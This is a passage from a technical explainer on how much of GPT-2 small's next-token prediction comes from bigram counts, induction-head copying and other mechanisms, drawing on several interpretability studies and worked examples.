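The savings from counts and copying can't be added together, because either method can predict many of the same tokens. An explicit predictor that combines both methods gets 27% of web tokens right, compared with 39% for GPT-2. Mechanisms other than bigrams and copying, including longer n-grams, probably account for 40% to 50% of GPT-2 small's improvement over unigram frequencies, measured in nats. This estimate is very rough because it combines figures from different models and datasets.

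### Dividing the credit for overlapping savings

In the earlier invented example, a unigram table had a loss of 7.5 nats and the whole model 3.2. Suppose that adding bigram counts to the unigram table saves 2.0 nats, adding a copying rule instead saves 0.8, and adding both saves 2.4. The separate savings sum to 2.8 nats, which counts 0.4 nats twice.

| Mechanism | Saving if added first (nats) | Saving if added last (nats) | Average of the two |
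|---|---|---|---|
| Counts | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Copying | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

Only the averages add up to the joint saving. This way of dividing a joint gain is called the Shapley value in game theory. It treats both mechanisms alike, but it is a convention for sharing credit and doesn't describe anything that happens inside the model. Copying's share of the model's 4.3-nat improvement is 19% if it is credited first, 9% if it is credited last and 14% on average. The two mechanisms' joint share is 56% in either order, which leaves 1.9 nats.

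The earlier example of a repeated "Barack Obama" shows how bigram counts and copying overlap on a single token. Suppose a unigram table gives the second "Obama" a probability of 0.01%, a surprisal of 9.21 nats. Adding bigram counts raises the probability to 80% and lowers the surprisal by 8.99 nats. Adding copying instead raises the probability to 60% and lowers the surprisal by 8.70 nats. Adding both raises it to 90% and lowers the surprisal by 9.10 nats, so copying lowers it by only 0.12 nats when added after bigram counts.

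### When counts decide whether to copy

In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) designed an artificial task to separate the two kinds of knowledge. They generated sequences of 256 characters from the bigram statistics of Shakespeare's writing, which uses 65 distinct characters. For each sequence, they chose a few trigger characters and gave each a fixed successor for that sequence only. If "q" is a trigger with the successor "z", "z" follows every "q" in that sequence. A model can learn the ordinary pairs from training, but it has to copy the triggers' successors from the context.

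A two-layer transformer was over 99% accurate at predicting successors it had already seen in the sequence when the triggers were always the same characters, and 95% accurate when they varied. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%.

To see how the two predictions combine, Bietti and colleagues also studied a simplified model. Its feed-forward layer can hold the logarithms of the bigram probabilities, while an induction head supplies the copied character. Since both add to the residual stream, the score of character $j$ after character $i$ is roughly

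$$\text{score}(j)=\ln P_2(j\mid i)+c\,[\,j=\text{copied character}\,]$$

where $c$ is the strength of the copying and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With fixed triggers, the feed-forward layer can leave the triggers out of its table. Each mechanism then handles its own characters, and their savings add up.

Varying triggers are harder to handle because the induction head responds to every repeated character, so the model has to determine when to use the head's output. Bigram counts help. Suppose the current character has a 10% chance of being a trigger and has appeared once before. If the character that followed it that time has a bigram probability of only 0.1%, the chance that the current character is a trigger rises to 63%. If the bigram probability is 30%, the chance falls below 1%, because bigram statistics already account for the pair.

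The trained model's predictions loosely fit this logic. Bietti and colleagues observed that the predictions often followed the induction head, but tended to follow the bigrams when the copied character was already among the top bigram predictions. Here counts make copying more useful, so the two together can reduce loss by more than the sum of their separate reductions. "Barack Obama" is the opposite case, where the combined reduction is smaller than that sum. Real text contains both kinds of case, so the net overlap has to be measured.

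The simplified model learned the bigram statistics quickly and the copying more slowly. Later in training, both parts departed slightly from the clean split between bigrams and copying. Bietti and colleagues suggest that the feed-forward layer had started to use the induction head's output, perhaps as a signal of when copying was appropriate.

The training data also affected how general the copying was. A model trained on successors that followed ordinary bigram statistics copied unusual successors less accurately than one trained on successors chosen uniformly at random. Repeated pairs in real text are often common pairs, so a language model could easily learn copying that partly relies on counts.

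The distinction between counting and copying is also less sharp than the names suggest, because the two differ mainly in where the counts come from. An induction head that attends only to exact matches and averages what followed them is computing n-gram frequencies from the current context. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) extends this to heads that spread their attention over partial matches. It proves that a two-layer induction circuit can then smooth its estimates by giving some weight to shorter matches, much as classical n-gram models do.

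### A predictor made from counts and copying

In *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-Head Ngram Models* (2024), Kim, Mantena and colleagues built a predictor that uses the ∞-gram model to look up the longest match in a large corpus and applies the same search to the context. They renamed it in *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head* (2025).

Exact matches are often too strict. In one of their examples, a text mentions "Mr. and Mrs. Smith", then "Mrs. Smith" again, and ends with "Mr.". The only exact match for "Mr." is the one before "and", so exact copying predicts "and". Kim and colleagues therefore added fuzzy matching, which scores two passages by how similar their next-token predictions are:

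$$s(x_1,x_2)=\exp\!\big(-\mathrm{JSD}(P_{\text{next}}(x_1),P_{\text{next}}(x_2))\big)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. "Mr." and "Mrs." have similar continuations, so "Smith" gets a high weight. A transformer with three or four layers, trained to imitate LLaMA-2 7B's similarities, calculates them with less compute.

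The complete predictor compares the corpus match with the exact match in the context. If either is longer than eight tokens, it uses the longer one, or the context match if they are equal. Otherwise it uses fuzzy copying. Kim and colleagues tested it with GPT-2's tokeniser and a context of 1,024 tokens, counting how often the top guess was correct.

| Predictor | FineWeb | The Pile |
|---|---|---|
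| Exact copying from the context | 17.2% | 37.0% |
| Fuzzy copying from the context | 25.2% | 38.7% |
| ∞-gram table from OpenWebText (9 billion tokens) | 25.5% | 22.7% |
| Complete predictor | 27.2% | 42.7% |
| GPT-2 | 39.0% | 52.3% |

Kim and colleagues label the neural model only "GPT-2", which usually means the small version. Their complete predictor has 70% of GPT-2's accuracy on FineWeb and 82% on the Pile. These percentages are not shares of the loss, which they don't report because the predictor, like the ∞-gram model alone, gives some tokens zero probability.

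The accuracy gain credited to fuzzy copying depends on whether it is added before or after the corpus table. On FineWeb, copying adds 25.2 percentage points when it goes first but only 1.7 when the table goes first. On the Pile, it adds 38.7 points when it goes first and 20.0 when it goes last. Copying has more left to contribute on the Pile because the table came from web pages, so it suits FineWeb much better than the Pile's code and technical writing.

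These numbers probably overstate the overlap, because the predictor picks one source for each token instead of mixing them. It ignores the corpus wherever the match is eight tokens or shorter, which excludes most of what bigrams and trigrams could add. In another test, which used LLaMA-2's tokeniser, a similar cut-off and a table built from 383 billion tokens of the Pile, the table alone got 39.3% of FineWeb tokens right and the complete predictor got 38.0%. A better rule for combining the sources could at least have matched the table.

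Fuzzy copying also involves more than copying, because the small transformer has to identify passages with similar continuations, an ability that comes from LLaMA-2's training. Some of what looks like copying in the table therefore comes from a neural language model. The rows for exact copying are a cleaner test, and in them copying does much worse than counts on FineWeb.

The 37.0% for exact copying on the Pile is surprisingly high, since Şahin and colleagues found that only 31.7% of the Pile's tokens complete a repeated pair. The tokeniser may explain part of the difference. GPT-2's tokeniser splits code indentation into many single spaces, which are very easy to copy. With LLaMA-2's tokeniser, the figure is 32.6%.

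*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) added attention heads that match n-grams in the context to several kinds of language model with about 340 million parameters. The transformer improved most. Its perplexity fell by 6.7%, which is a drop in loss of about 0.07 nats, so ordinary training had evidently left some useful copying unlearned. A perfect combination of counts and copying could therefore predict some tokens better than GPT-2 small does, and the share formula would then count reductions in loss that GPT-2 small doesn't achieve.

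### Building up from the bigram subnetwork

An explicit predictor shows how well counts and copying can predict the next token without GPT-2 small. Chang and Bergen propose a way to measure their contribution inside the model, using the bigram subnetworks they found by training masks over the weights. Researchers would restore known circuits to a subnetwork one at a time and check whether the predictions change as expected. Most earlier studies tested a circuit alone or inside the full model, and neither method shows how one circuit builds on another.

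The loss after each addition would show how much of the gap to the full model the new circuit closes:

$$\text{gap closed}=\frac{L_{\text{bigram}}-L_{\text{bigram+circuit}}}{L_{\text{bigram}}-L_{\text{model}}}$$

In the earlier example with invented losses, restoring copying would lower the loss from 5.5 to 5.1 nats, while the full model reaches 3.2. Copying would then close 0.4 nats of the 2.3-nat gap, or 17%. This procedure always credits bigrams before copying.

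Induction heads are the natural first addition to the bigram subnetwork. In GPT-2 small, the circuit could begin with the previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11 and the induction heads 5.1 and 5.5. These four heads have 786,432 weights in total (196,608 each), compared with 904,866 in the bigram subnetwork. The combined network would use about 2% of the model's non-embedding weights.

Chang and Bergen published their subnetworks for this purpose but did not add the circuits themselves. The experiment would probably run into trouble at the first step, for two reasons:

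- GPT-2 small's induction heads appear to match tokens after the first MLP layer has transformed them. The bigram subnetwork keeps only a small part of that layer, so the heads would receive unfamiliar input.
- The textbook account restored only 35% of the induction heads' contribution in Redwood's two-layer model, so the circuit would probably need other first-layer heads too.

A poor result would therefore not prove that copying reduces loss only a little. Researchers could first check that the combined network copies by testing it on repeated random tokens, before measuring its loss on OpenWebText. Adding random heads of the same size would provide a comparison. If the network failed the copying test, researchers could run a new mask search to find the missing weights, but this might also create a copying mechanism that the original model doesn't use.

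*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes a whole model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters trained on part of the Pile. The method splits the model's weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, each the product of two vectors, and trains a second network to estimate which pieces matter for each prediction. About 10,000 of the pieces are ever used, and an average of 205 matter at any one position.

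| Pieces kept | Loss on validation text (nats) | Point in training with the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Pieces with any importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column compares each loss with the original model's training curve. The model had reached a loss of 3.02 after 8% of its training compute. That loss is 96% of the way from uniform guessing to the finished model's loss. A small remaining gap in nats can represent most of what a model learned during training, because the early reductions in loss take so little compute.

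These losses can't be compared with the share that counts and copying explain, because Braun and colleagues choose which pieces to keep separately for each prediction, and a piece can take part in any kind of computation. Sorting the pieces into bigram prediction, copying and everything else, then measuring the loss with each group removed, would come much closer to measuring that share. The pieces would also have to be reliable enough for such a test. When Braun and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to switch supposedly unimportant pieces on or off, a short search found settings that did moderate harm, but a long one found settings that made the predictions useless.

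### What the remaining loss consists of

On the Pile, bigram counts lower the loss by about 2.3 nats relative to unigram frequencies, and GPT-2 small lowers it by 4.4 to 5.0. Copying accounts for roughly another 0.25 to 0.3 nats, if the estimate from Olsson and colleagues applies here. That estimate covers only the reduction beyond what the models achieve by other means, so it can be added to the bigram figure. Other mechanisms would then account for the remaining 1.8 to 2.4 nats or so of GPT-2 small's reduction, or somewhat less if copying's effect before the 50th token is included.

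The complete predictor of Kim and colleagues also falls well short of GPT-2 in accuracy, getting 27.2% of FineWeb tokens right against GPT-2's 39.0%. GPT-2 is therefore right and the predictor wrong on at least 11.8% of the tokens. On at least another third of the tokens, both models' top guesses are wrong. Most of the loss on that third is part of GPT-2 small's own loss, which is 3.12 nats on OpenWebText and which an account of the model's successes does not have to explain.

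Tokens in the remainder have a predictable continuation that depends on more than the current token and has not appeared earlier in the text. Some examples are:

- In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb depends on "keys", while a bigram table sees only "cabinet".
- After "no" in a Spanish text, the bag of recent tokens can favour Spanish words, even if the particular pair is new.
- After "John gave a drink to", the name mover heads supply "Mary" without induction.
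- The end of a stock phrase such as "on the other hand" is easy for a 4-gram table on its first appearance, though not for a bigram table.

The last example belongs to counts in the wider sense. Measuring the loss of a smoothed 5-gram table on the same text would show how much of the remaining 2 nats or so comes from such phrases.

GPT-2 small seems to gain little from distant text. In *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, O'Connor and Andreas (2021) trained models with GPT-2's architecture from scratch on WikiText-103. Extending the context from 256 tokens to 768 lowered perplexity by only about 4%, which is a drop in loss of about 0.04 nats. If GPT-2 small behaves like these models, most of what it gains from context must come from the last few hundred tokens.

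O'Connor and Andreas wanted to know which features of the more distant text were useful. They altered a block of 512 tokens, left the text after it intact, and trained a separate model for each kind of alteration, so that the altered text was familiar to the model. They then calculated how much of the block's benefit the alteration removed:

$$\text{benefit lost}=\frac{L_{\text{altered}}-L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}}-L_{\text{full}}}$$

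$L_{\text{full}}$ is the loss with the original block and $L_{\text{none}}$ is the loss without it. If the block lowers the loss from 3.40 to 3.30 nats and a shuffled version lowers it only to 3.34, shuffling removes 40% of the benefit.

| Change to the block | Benefit lost, first 256 tokens after it | Benefit lost, next 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle groups of three words across the block | 31% | 50% |
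| Shuffle groups of three words within each sentence | 16% | 35% |
| Shuffle words within each group of three | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle whole sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Replace the block with the text just before it | 55% | 69% |

Shuffling whole sentences keeps nearly every pair of neighbouring words intact and preserves most of the benefit. Shuffling all the words breaks most pairs and removes far more of the benefit, especially for the more distant predictions. We would expect this if copying supplied much of the benefit, although local word order could also help in other ways.

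In the first 256 tokens, 59% of the benefit remains even when all the words are in random order. A model can still use the shuffled block to identify the topic or to raise the probability of words that have already appeared. It can also do some ordinary copying, because O'Connor and Andreas shuffled whole words. The pieces of a name like "Dursley" stayed together, so an induction head could still complete it.

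The general topic accounts for less than half of the benefit. The text just before the block usually has the same subject, but replacing the block with that text removes 55% of the benefit for nearby predictions and 69% for distant ones. Specific words and phrases in the block therefore matter too.

Nouns seem to carry much of this information. When O'Connor and Andreas deleted all words except nouns from the block, most of the benefit remained for the first 256 tokens, and predictions for the next 256 improved. A list of nouns still contains names and the main subjects of a text, but very little of its grammar. They write in their abstract that this deletion, or shuffling words within sentences, removes less than 15% of the usable information. For shuffling, that claim is too strong for the distant predictions, where it removed 55%.

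These percentages measure only the models' gain from text before the most recent tokens, and for the distant predictions that gain is a few hundredths of a nat. Grammar may matter much more within the current sentence, which O'Connor and Andreas mostly left unaltered. Applying the same alterations to the last 5, 20 and 100 tokens would better divide up the 1.8 to 2.4 nats that bigrams and copying leave unexplained.
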